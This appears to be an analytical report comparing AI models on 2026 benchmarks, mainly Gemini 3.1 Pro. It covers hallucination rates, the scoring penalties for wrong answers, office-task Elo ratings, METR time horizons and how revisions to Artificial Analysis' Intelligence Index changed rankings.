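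Anyone can repeat part of the comparison, because Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the questions along with its instructions for the models and the grader. A model with 53% accuracy would fail to answer about 280 of them correctly, so its hallucination rate would have a standard error of about three percentage points. A test of that size can easily distinguish 88% from 50%, but not 50% from 46%. The company warns that the public set is too small to compare models within a single field.

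### A lower rate can come with more wrong answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 50% was not unusually low. In January, VentureBeat had reported 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. Gemini stood out for combining such a rate with much higher accuracy. The next table uses the March results.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Unanswered or partly right | Hallucination rate | Omniscience Index |
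|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 40 | 4 | 91% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 46 | 33 | 21 | 61% | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (max) | 40 | 28 | 32 | 46% | 12 |
| GLM-5 | 27 | 25 | 48 | 34% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 44 | 45 | 11 | 80% | −1 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (reasoning) | 17 | 22 | 61 | 26% | −4 |

GLM-5 had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, 34% against 50%, but it gave more wrong answers and only half as many right ones. Its rate was low because it declined most of the many questions it could not answer correctly. A buyer who wants more right answers or fewer wrong ones would pick the worse model by comparing hallucination rates alone.

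The effort setting also changes the result, and more effort doesn't always improve it. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38 of every 100 questions right and 38 wrong. At xhigh, the extra reasoning led it to attempt more questions, and it got six more right and seven more wrong. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6's hallucination rate fell from 76% without reasoning to 61% at max effort.

A model that does well overall may still be weak in a particular field. When Artificial Analysis introduced the benchmark, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A law firm would learn more from the results for law than from any of the totals above. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries such as the United States and Britain, so a reader can infer little from the totals about how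 well a model knows French tax law, for example.

### How much the fall added to the Intelligence Index

The 38-point fall in the hallucination rate accounted for 2.4 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro's nine-point gain over Gemini 3 Pro, and the slight drop in accuracy subtracted less than 0.1.

Gemini's progress on the physics problems in CritPt added only 0.6 points to the index. Its rating on the office work in GDPval-AA rose by just over 100, which added only about 0.8 points. The other seven benchmarks together added the remaining roughly five points, which means most of Google's gain had nothing to do with hallucination.

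The fall was not necessary for first place either. If Gemini 3.1 Pro had kept its predecessor's hallucination rate and all its other results had stayed the same, it would have scored about 54.6, still 1.6 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6. But a lead that small would have been hard to distinguish from chance.

### Why wrong answers carry a penalty

Most knowledge tests report only the share of correct answers. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such tests are part of the reason models keep making things up. A wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so developers who train models to do well on these tests teach them to guess. Artificial Analysis cites this argument as its reason for penalizing wrong answers.

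Suppose a model has a probability *p* of guessing correctly. On an accuracy-only test, a guess adds *p* points on average and declining to answer adds none, so guessing raises the expected score whenever *p* is above zero. The Omniscience Index subtracts a point for a wrong answer, so a guess adds *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one half. A model that guesses on 100 questions with a 20% chance of success on each gains 20 points on average on the accuracy-only test and loses 60 on the Omniscience Index's scoring.

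The penalty does not suit every kind of work. Artificial Analysis said in its launch announcement that trying something that may fail can be useful in tasks such as writing new software features, but that a model should never make up facts. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but a reader may see no difference between a made-up date or court ruling and a real one.

The size of the penalty is also a matter of judgment. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above k / (1 + k). That threshold is 33% for a penalty of half a point and 75% for a penalty of three points. The instructions don't include the size of the penalty, so a model that answers whenever it is 40% sure may be following them reasonably and still lose points.

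A buyer can choose how heavily to penalize wrong answers based on the work. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a spring 2026 comparison of models, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26 on the Omniscience Index with a hallucination rate of 36%. This works out to about 46 right and 20 wrong answers per 100, compared with 55 and 22 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.7 is the better choice only if a wrong answer does more than three or four times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of drug doses, but probably not of background research that someone will check.

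GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in the same comparison, 57%, but scored only 20 on the Omniscience Index because it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100. It beats Gemini 3.1 Pro only if wrong answers do almost no harm.

### The model that never answers

Artificial Analysis acknowledges a weakness in the Omniscience Index. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. It would also have beaten GPT-5.2 at xhigh in March, despite being useless. The company noted that none of the models it tested came close to declining every question. The most cautious one still attempted 42%, and the next most cautious 65%. It suggested that a future version might subtract only half a point for a wrong answer. A model that got half of all the questions right and half wrong would then score 25 instead of zero, and would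 rank well above one that never answered.

The problem was worse in version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index, which used accuracy and the non-hallucination figure instead of the Omniscience Index. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and earn the full 6.25 points for non-hallucination. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 6.4 points from the two AA-Omniscience figures together, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 5.3 and Gemini 3 Pro earned 4.1. A developer could have raised Gemini 3 Pro's index score by about two points by making it decline all short factual questions.

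A model's combined score could fall even if it answered more questions correctly. If Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered one more of the questions it had declined, it would have 54 right, 23.5 wrong and 22.5 unanswered. Its accuracy would rise by one point, but its hallucination rate would rise from 50% to 51.1%, because the same number of wrong answers would be divided by a smaller number of missed questions. With accuracy and non-hallucination weighted equally, the combined score would fall slightly. The index would change by less than 0.01 points, but the example shows that the non-hallucination figure is a poor measure of progress by itself.

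Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has given accuracy twice the weight of non-hallucination, which reduces the benefit of refusing to answer. Models that decline almost everything still do well in the ranking by hallucination rate. In August 2026 the lowest listed rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, judging by its name. A rate of 1% means that it declined, or got partly right, 99% of the questions it did not answer correctly. A listed rate of 0% may be a gap in the data. The March page listed 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, for which Artificial Analysis had reported 48% at the benchmark's launch.

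### The Decoder's fact-checking test

Initial results from a fact-checking test by the news outlet The Decoder seem to contradict the improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro, which had already done poorly, and far fewer than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2.

The two results may have the same cause. If a model becomes more willing to say that it can't confirm something, its hallucination rate falls, but so does the number of statements it verifies. The more cautious model would then do worse on a test that counts only verified statements. That may well be a real failure for an editor, who gets little help from a fact-checker that leaves three-quarters of an article unchecked.

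Alternatively, the test may measure a different skill from fact-checking, which usually involves finding sources and comparing them with a claim. AA-Omniscience tests memory without any sources, so Gemini could have become better at judging its own memory while still searching badly or giving up on a search too early.

The Decoder did not say how many statements it used, whether the models could search the web, or how Gemini classified the statements it failed to verify. Calling a true statement false is a more serious error than leaving it open. If the test used 40 statements, a result of 25% would have a standard error of seven percentage points, and a modest gap between the two Gemini models could easily be due to chance. The test is therefore weak evidence about hallucination, but it gives journalists a reason to try the model on their own articles before relying on it.

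### Other tests of factual accuracy

Google and other companies run tests that could help settle the question, but the results below are for Gemini 3 Pro and other models, not Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they can't confirm the improvement that Artificial Analysis measured. They do show how much the meaning of "factual" varies between tests.

| Test | What the model does | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience | Answers expert questions from memory | Right answers, with a penalty for wrong ones |
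| SimpleQA Verified | Answers short questions from memory | Right answers |
| FACTS | Answers from memory, documents, images and web search | Average accuracy on the four parts |
| Vectara's leaderboard | Summarizes an article it is given | Whether the summary is faithful to the article |

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which fits the rise on AA-Omniscience between the same two models. But accuracy on such a test could easily fail to show the change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, because replacing a wrong answer with no answer leaves accuracy unchanged.

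An accuracy score can also make a cautious model look ignorant, because it gives no credit for declining to answer. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite model evaluation* reports that when Google ran Claude 4.5 Haiku on SimpleQA Verified, the model consistently refused to answer, saying it had no reliable information. The same habit gave Haiku one of the lowest hallucination rates of any model on AA-Omniscience.

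FACTS, a set of tests from Google, is broader. It averages separate scores for answering from documents, images, memory and web search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) put Gemini 3 Pro first with an average of 68.8%, but the model scored 69.0% for documents and only 46.1% for images. Its improvement over Gemini 2.5 Pro was also uneven, as Google DeepMind reported 55% fewer errors in the search part and 35% fewer in the memory part. The search part is probably closer to The Decoder's fact-checking than AA-Omniscience is.

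The software company Vectara asks models to summarize unpublished articles and checks the summaries for hallucinations, meaning claims that the articles do not support. Each article contains all the facts a model needs, so a small model that would fail most of AA-Omniscience could do well by staying close to the text. For a company that wants to summarize its own reports, this test is a better guide than the fall from 88% to 50%, which concerns questions a model must answer from memory.

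### Results since February

Gemini 3.1 Pro was still first on the Omniscience Index in late April, with 33 points against 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a new record, which Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed to high accuracy rather than a low hallucination rate. By August, its score was 43. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions, because Fable 5 passes some requests to that model.

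Fable 5.1, tested in September, is another example of how misleading the rate can be. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, nine percentage points higher than Fable 5's, but it gave only about two more wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave about two more right answers, so its Omniscience Index did not change. The rate rose so much because Fable 5.1 had only 33 questions per 100 without a correct answer, so each additional error added about three percentage points.

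In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of the benchmark. The company removed the published questions, corrected faulty ones, dropped those that had become too easy and added new ones. The benchmark now has 3,000 questions, according to its methodology. Artificial Analysis reported that scores fell by two points on average but that the median fall was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. The company advises against comparing scores across the two versions, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 33 has no exact equivalent among current scores.

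Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Google back in first place at the start of November. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. These results predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which came out later that month.

Gemini 4 Carbon's score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply about 59 right answers, 5 wrong and 37 unanswered per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 had 68 right, 22 wrong and 10 unanswered. Gemini 4 Carbon now beats Fable 5.1 by declining far more questions, the same change that lifted Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but its overall score was not among the top three, which means that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

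## How the model did on practical work and in other tests

Gemini 3.1 Pro led the index even though four rival models scored higher on GDPval-AA, the index's test of office work. The test uses GDPval, a set of 220 tasks that OpenAI developed with professionals and published in September 2025. The tasks cover 44 occupations in nine industries, and each requires finished files, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet.

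Artificial Analysis publishes a few of the tasks in full. In one, a supervisor in an electronics store needs a daily task list as a PDF, with room for employees' initials and the manager's signature. In another, a touring band needs a one-page stage plan that shows every microphone, amplifier and monitor. A third is to make a spreadsheet for planning a 24-foot meat and seafood case, which has to show every pan, add up the space used, print well and include instructions for beginners.

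### From a task to a rating

Each model works on an isolated computer that holds any reference files for the task. It can run commands, search the web, read web pages and view images, and it finishes by submitting the files to be judged. Artificial Analysis' current methodology, which covers a later version of the test, allows a model up to 250 turns and lets it abandon a task as impossible.

A judge then compares two anonymous submissions for the same task and picks a winner or declares a tie. In February, the judge was one of Google's models. In the current version, the judge receives documents as both text and images, so layout can count as well as content. Artificial Analysis first pairs each model with a wide range of opponents, then mostly with opponents of similar strength, because a predictable result adds little information.

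The results determine the Elo ratings. If a model's rating is *d* points above its opponent's, the formula is:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A tie counts as half a win. Equal ratings mean an expected win rate of 50%, and a 400-point lead means 91%. Artificial Analysis works backward from the observed results to the ratings that make them most likely. If there were only two models and one won three-quarters of the comparisons, its rating would be 191 points higher than the other's. The scale also needs a fixed point. On the 6 March leaderboard, GPT-5.1 without reasoning had a rating of exactly 1000 with no margin of error, so it was evidently the reference model.

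The formula reproduces the company's own figures. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6 nearly 150 points ahead of GPT-5.2 and reported an implied win rate of about 70%. For 150 points, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.375)), or 70.3%. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) reported an expected win rate of over 85% for Sonnet 4.6 against Sonnet 4.5. Their March ratings of 1633 and 1276 imply 89%.

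### Gemini's chances against its rivals

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating was 1316, more than 100 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. The table compares the two models with the four that rated higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ratings for Sonnet, Opus and GLM-5 come from Artificial Analysis' announcements in February, and those for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro come from the leaderboard of 6 March.

| Opponent | Rating | Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead | Gemini 3.1 Pro's expected win rate |
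|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1633 | −317 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1606 | −290 | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1462 | −146 | 30% |
| GLM-5 | 1412 | −96 | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1201 | +115 | 66% |

If Gemini and Opus each prepared the same 20 documents, the judge would probably prefer Gemini's version of about three. Of the four models, the open-weight GLM-5 has the smallest lead over Gemini, but that lead is also too large to be chance. In March it was 102 points, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 144, so Gemini's expected win rate against GLM-5 is between 30% and 41%.

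Effort settings don't explain the gap either. On the March leaderboard, Opus 4.6 was rated 1579 with reasoning switched off, and Sonnet 4.6 was rated 1440 without reasoning and at low effort. Both were well above Gemini, which was by then rated 1311.

*Gemini Takes the Lead* gives GDPval-AA results of 40% for Gemini, 57% for Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for GLM-5. These are almost certainly the converted ratings that feed into the index, and they are not shares of tasks completed. The formula used earlier to rebuild Gemini's score converts the ratings to 40.8%, 56.7% and 45.6%, and this match further supports the formula.

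Ratings and win rates don't show whether the work is good enough to use. In OpenAI's original test, as Epoch AI describes it, an expert in the field compares a model's file with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. GDPval-AA compares models only with each other, so a model could win 84% of comparisons with files that still need an hour of corrections, or lose most of them with files a manager would accept.

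The ratings also apply to models accessed through an API and run with Stirrup, Artificial Analysis's control program. When the company tested several consumer apps on the same tasks, those based on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro all did worse than the same models in Stirrup. Google's app had the largest gap, scoring 972 against 1201 in Stirrup. The rating of 1316 may therefore not apply to the Gemini app, although the company tested the app only with the older Gemini 3 Pro.

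### Leading the index while trailing in office work

GDPval-AA makes up a sixth of the index, and converting its ratings to index points shrinks large differences. Sonnet 4.6's lead of 317 rating points over Gemini amounted to only 2.6 index points, and GLM-5's lead amounted to 0.8. Gemini easily made up for both on the other benchmarks.

Most of those benchmarks check a specific result, such as whether a physics answer is correct or a repaired program passes its tests. Presentation also matters in practical tasks, so a stage plan that contains every required microphone can still lose to one that is easier to read. Artificial Analysis published several models' versions of a video production schedule as an example. It praised the professional layout of Opus 4.6's version and called GPT-5.2's more simplistic, a plain table that left part of the page empty.

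Opus 4.6 also put more work into each task than Opus 4.5 did. It took more turns and more often viewed images of its own files to find and fix problems. It used about 160 million tokens on the 220 tasks, or roughly 730,000 per task. Gemini used an estimated 161 million tokens on all ten benchmarks together (see the section on cost), so it must have used far fewer than Opus on GDPval-AA. Using few tokens made Gemini cheap to test, but it may also have lowered its score on office work.

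But more tokens don't guarantee better files. GPT-5.2 used far more tokens than Opus and had a lower rating. Sonnet 4.6 used 280 million, and its 27-point lead over Opus was within the margin of error. Sonnet's run cost slightly more than Opus's, despite its lower prices.

### A different result in professional services

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor that also tests long professional tasks. The tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and law, and models have to work across several applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, quotes Mercor's announcement that Gemini 3.1 Pro led in banking and consulting and completed five tasks that no model had managed before. Google's smaller Gemini 3 Flash stayed narrowly ahead in law.

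A Hacker News commenter copied the overall scores as 33.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29.8% for Opus 4.6 and 27.6% for GPT-5.2 Codex. If Mercor used the 480 tasks in its public release, Gemini's lead of 3.4 percentage points over Opus is only slightly larger than its standard error of 3.0, so chance could easily have produced it. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gemini was simply bad at professional work.

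The grading may explain the difference. When Artificial Analysis runs APEX-Agents, an attempt passes only if it meets every listed requirement, so an attractive layout doesn't count unless it is one of them. If Mercor grades similarly, Gemini may have been better at including the required content than at producing the file a judge would prefer. APEX-Agents would then matter more to a bank that wants correct figures in a financial model, while GDPval-AA would matter more to a consultant who sends slides to clients. Even the best model failed two-thirds of the APEX-Agents tasks, so either buyer would have had to check the work.

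### ARC-AGI-2 and its price per puzzle

The best outside support for Gemini's first place came from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles from the ARC Prize organization. Each puzzle shows a few colored grids before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes what ARC-AGI-2 measures as "passive fluid intelligence", roughly the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems when all the information is provided. ARC Prize tested Gemini on unpublished puzzles.

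| Model | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | $0.96 | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 69.2% | $3.47 | $5.01 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |

Gemini solved more puzzles than Opus at 28% of the cost, so the test supports both the February ranking and the claim of "less than half" the cost. The cost advantage is more certain than the lead in score. If the set has 120 puzzles, as in ARC Prize's public competition, the lead of 7.9 percentage points is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could be luck. The improvement over Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% is about eight times its standard error, which is too large to plausibly be luck.

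The cost ratio depends on Opus's effort setting. Mowshowitz points out that Opus could also score in the mid-60s for modestly more than Gemini's price. A buyer who accepts that lower score would save much less by switching to Gemini.

Deep Think, Google's mode for hard problems, solved 7.5 more puzzles per hundred than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Running 100 puzzles would cost $1,362 instead of $96, or about $169 for each additional puzzle solved.

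ARC-AGI-2 is limited in the same way as most of the index, in that the model receives a complete problem and returns an answer. ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions or a stated goal. According to a post on Elektrine, the first results were 0.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.3% for GPT-5.4. Scores this close to zero are almost useless for comparing the models. Gemini was again the cheapest of the three, with a run costing about $2,200, compared with $8,900 for Opus.

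### Programming: Arena and METR

Gemini's scores on the index's two programming benchmarks were among its best, but it did less well in outside tests of programming. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that the model placed seventh for coding on Arena, a website where users compare work by two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer.

Seventh place could still mean a small gap. In the spring, *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach* reported ratings of 1,542 for Opus 4.6 and 1,530 for GLM-5.1 on Arena's Code leaderboard. On the usual Elo scale, a 12-point difference means users would prefer Opus about 52% of the time. Arena's ratings also depend on which result users like, while the index's coding benchmarks check whether the code works.

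METR, a research organization that tests AI agents, measures how long a task can be before a model is likely to fail. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals first complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR uses their times to measure difficulty. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted success rate falls to 50%. It does not measure how long the model works.

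METR added Gemini 3.1 Pro on 15 April 2026. The figures below, with their ranges of uncertainty, come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |

Opus has almost twice Gemini's time horizon at 50% reliability, but Gemini leads at 80%. The order can change because Opus's success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each model's two horizons gives Gemini a 92% chance of success on a 30-minute task and Opus 87%. On an eight-hour task, Gemini's chance is 45% and Opus's is 56%. The curves cross at about two and a quarter hours.

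All of these ranges overlap, and Opus's longer horizon is especially uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus's horizon shrinks by 40% without the publicly available tasks, mostly because Opus did very well on one public set. That would leave about 7.2 hours, close to Gemini's 6.4. METR also warns that its curve is very sensitive to failures on easy tasks, which tend to lengthen the 50% horizon and shorten the 80% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves would cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR's results are therefore compatible with either model being the better programmer.

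### Epoch AI and other combined rankings

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index estimates a model's general ability from many benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156 and ranked third of 161 models when it came out. Epoch AI's results for individual benchmarks show where the model was strong and weak.

| Epoch AI's result | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 156 | 156 | 157 |
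| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 76% | 79% | – |
| MirrorCode (programming) | 9% | 33% | – |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| Chess puzzles | 51% | 21% | 60% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 74% | 47% | – |

The three models are practically tied on Epoch AI's combined measure, so Gemini is among the leaders but not clearly ahead. A mathematician would have had good reason to try GPT-5.2 first, because it had an advantage in mathematics, a subject for which version 4.0 of the index had no dedicated benchmark.

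In programming, the three-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is too small to matter much, because with about 500 problems it is close to one standard error. The gap on MirrorCode is more serious, since Opus solved more than three times as much of it as Gemini did. This is more consistent with Gemini's worse result on Arena than with its lead on the index's coding benchmarks. SimpleQA Verified, by contrast, supports Gemini's high accuracy on AA-Omniscience.

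Mowshowitz reports that Gemini also led two other combined rankings. It scored 79.9 on LiveBench, about 3.6 points ahead of Opus 4.6, and was far ahead on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard for text and overall. These results help confirm that the February result did not depend on one company's procedure, but they are not fully independent evidence. The Center for AI Safety helped create Humanity's Last Exam, on which Gemini also led, and combined rankings often share benchmarks or test similar skills.

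Brokk, a company that makes programming tools, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro one tier above Opus, in the same tier as GPT-5.2 and the small open-weight model Qwen 3.5 27B. It ranked Google's cheaper Gemini Flash higher still. The ranking probably favors low cost or speed, so it doesn't prove that Gemini wrote better code than Opus.

### Reports from long working sessions

Mowshowitz also collected early reactions from users, including several named people who described what they did. Aldo Cortesi spent five hours with the model in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for programming. Cortesi found that it used tools and followed instructions better than before, but called it "strictly worse than either Claude or Codex" for planning and writing code. Eleanor Berger found it very smart and more capable as an agent than earlier Gemini models, with odd taste in code. At first, Berger also struggled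 to finish a session because of API errors and usage limits.

Dominik Lukes found the model powerful for producing something in one attempt, such as a complex drawing, but did not trust it with a large body of code, where it might make changes nobody had asked for. Petr Baudis also found it powerful in single responses, but listed faults that would matter to a company building a product on it, including empty replies and one word repeated thousands of times.

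These accounts are weak evidence of how often such problems occur. One writer selected them, most date from the model's first days, and annoyed users may be more likely to post. Cortesi spent five hours testing Google's tool as well as its model, and suggested that the model might do better through the API with different software. GDPval-AA avoids that problem by running every model in the same software, Stirrup, and Gemini trailed there too.

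The reports are most useful for deciding what to try. A company that wants an agent to work on a large program could have Gemini and a rival model attempt the same few repairs in the company's own code, then count the successful repairs and the unwanted changes.

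## How long first place lasted and what index revisions changed

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in February 2026. By September, its score had fallen to 30 because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 that month, four points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's February score but 23 points above its score on the revised index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

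A model's own score helps show why it dropped in the ranking. If the score is unchanged and a rival's is now higher, the rival has overtaken it. If the score has moved by several points, Artificial Analysis has probably revised the index, and only scores from the same version are comparable. Rivals overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro in the spring, and from June a series of revisions cut its score by almost half.

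### Overtaken on the same scale

Version 4.0 stayed in use until mid-June, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on it remained 57.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched that score in March, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in April. Later in April, GPT-5.5 took a clear lead for OpenAI with a score of 60. By then Gemini had been first, alone or tied, for about two months.

By the end of May, Claude Opus 4.8 had passed GPT-5.5. The table shows the top of the ranking on 7 June, shortly before the revision. The data comes from a third-party copy, MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026).

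| Model | Developer | Intelligence Index v4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 60.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 57.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 56.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Alibaba | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google | 55.3 |

Four of these models round to 57. The gaps between them are a small fraction of the likely error, so the scores don't show that Opus 4.7 overtook Gemini or that GPT-5.4 failed to. GPT-5.5's three-point lead over Gemini is more convincing, and Opus 4.8's 4.2-point lead is about as firm as Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6 in February.

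Another copy of the ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), includes several effort settings. On 31 May GPT-5.5 scored 60 at xhigh, 59 at high and 57 at medium, and the medium score matched Gemini's February result. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's smaller and usually cheaper Flash line, was only two points behind.

### From 57 to 46 in June

On 16 June Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell to 46. The next table compares the scores announced that day with those of 7 June. The changes are accurate to about half a point, because the company rounded the new scores.

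| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |

All six models lost points within nine days, which no change in the models could explain. Gemini lost twice as many points as either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so it went from three points behind GPT-5.5 to nine.

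Gemini's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro shrank from 5.7 points to 2, while its deficit to GPT-5.5 tripled. A wider scale alone would have stretched every gap, so the new tests must also have favored different strengths. One pair of models in the table switched order, with MiMo-V2.5-Pro going from 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on version 4.0 to 2 points behind it on version 4.1.

In version 4.1, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because leading models had nearly mastered it. It also gave the remaining benchmarks new weights and replaced three benchmarks with harder or revised ones. Readers can estimate the effect of each change on Gemini's score from the benchmark results and weights given earlier in this report.

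| Step | Gemini 3.1 Pro's score |
|---|---|
| Version 4.0, rebuilt from its parts | 57.0 |
| Without IFBench, other weights scaled up | 55.7 |
| With version 4.1's weights, on the old tests | 57.6 |
| With the three new tests (version 4.1) | 46 |

The weights were not responsible for the fall. Losing IFBench, where Gemini had scored 77%, cost it 1.3 points, but the new weights more than made up for that by giving a larger share to simulated customer service, where Gemini had scored almost 96%. The entire fall, about 11.6 points by this estimate, came from replacing three tests:

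| Old test | New test | Weight in version 4.1 | Gemini's old result | Points the old result would have earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 40.8 | 8.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 53.8 | 8.6 |
| 𝜏²-Bench Telecom | 𝜏³-Banking | 14% | 95.6 | 13.4 |
| Total | | 50% | 60.3 (average) | 30.2 |

If Gemini's results on the other benchmarks hadn't changed since February, they were worth 27.4 points under the new weights. That leaves 18.6 points from the three new tests, an average result of 37% instead of 60%.

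The new customer-service test, 𝜏³-Banking, probably lowered Gemini's score the most. If Gemini had kept its old customer-service result, the other two tests could have contributed only 5.2 points. Its average on office work and command-line tasks would then have fallen from 47% to about 14%, which is hard to believe. A score of about 13% on 𝜏³-Banking would explain the whole fall even if the other two results had stayed the same. The fall most likely happened because a benchmark on which nearly every leading model succeeded was replaced by one on which most attempts failed, and because Gemini also scored somewhat lower elsewhere.

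The other two replacements changed how long models can work as well as how difficult the tests are. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks instead of 44, raises the limit on rounds of commands from 100 to 250, and removes the limit on input tokens. GDPval-AA v2 also allows 250 turns instead of 100. Higher limits help a model that uses extra steps well, and Gemini tended to finish with fewer tokens than Opus.

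GDPval-AA v2 also has a new reference point, which sets the performance of human experts at 1000. If the conversion worked out earlier still applied, lowering every rating by 100 would take one index point off every model and leave the gaps between them unchanged. A new reference point alone therefore can't explain why Gemini lost more than GPT-5.5.

### Did Opus 4.6 move ahead of Gemini?

The June announcement compares Gemini with newer rivals but gives no score for Claude Opus 4.6, February's runner-up. The February results still narrow down what could have happened.

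Under version 4.1's weights, the benchmarks that the revision kept gave Gemini a 3.2-point lead over Opus 4.6. The three new tests made up half of the index, so Opus would have moved ahead if it beat Gemini on them by more than 6.3 percentage points on average. On the tests they replaced, Opus had led by an average of 2.4 percentage points because it was stronger at office work.

That makes a reversal quite possible. If Opus kept its 290-point rating lead in office work, that alone would have given it 2.9 of the 3.2 points it needed. A lead of one percentage point on the other two tests would then have put it ahead. Opus had trailed on the older versions of both, though by too little to rule out chance.

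Opus 4.6 needed to lose fewer than 6.9 points to stay above 46. It would have scored about 47.5, narrowly beating Gemini, if it lost 5.4 points like its successor Opus 4.8, but about 42 if it lost 11 like MiniMax M3. Opus 4.8 is the closest relative, but it is also a stronger model, and the models that started lower mostly lost more. The February order may have reversed in June, but these figures don't establish that. They do show that Gemini's lead over Opus 4.6 depended on which tests the company was using that month.

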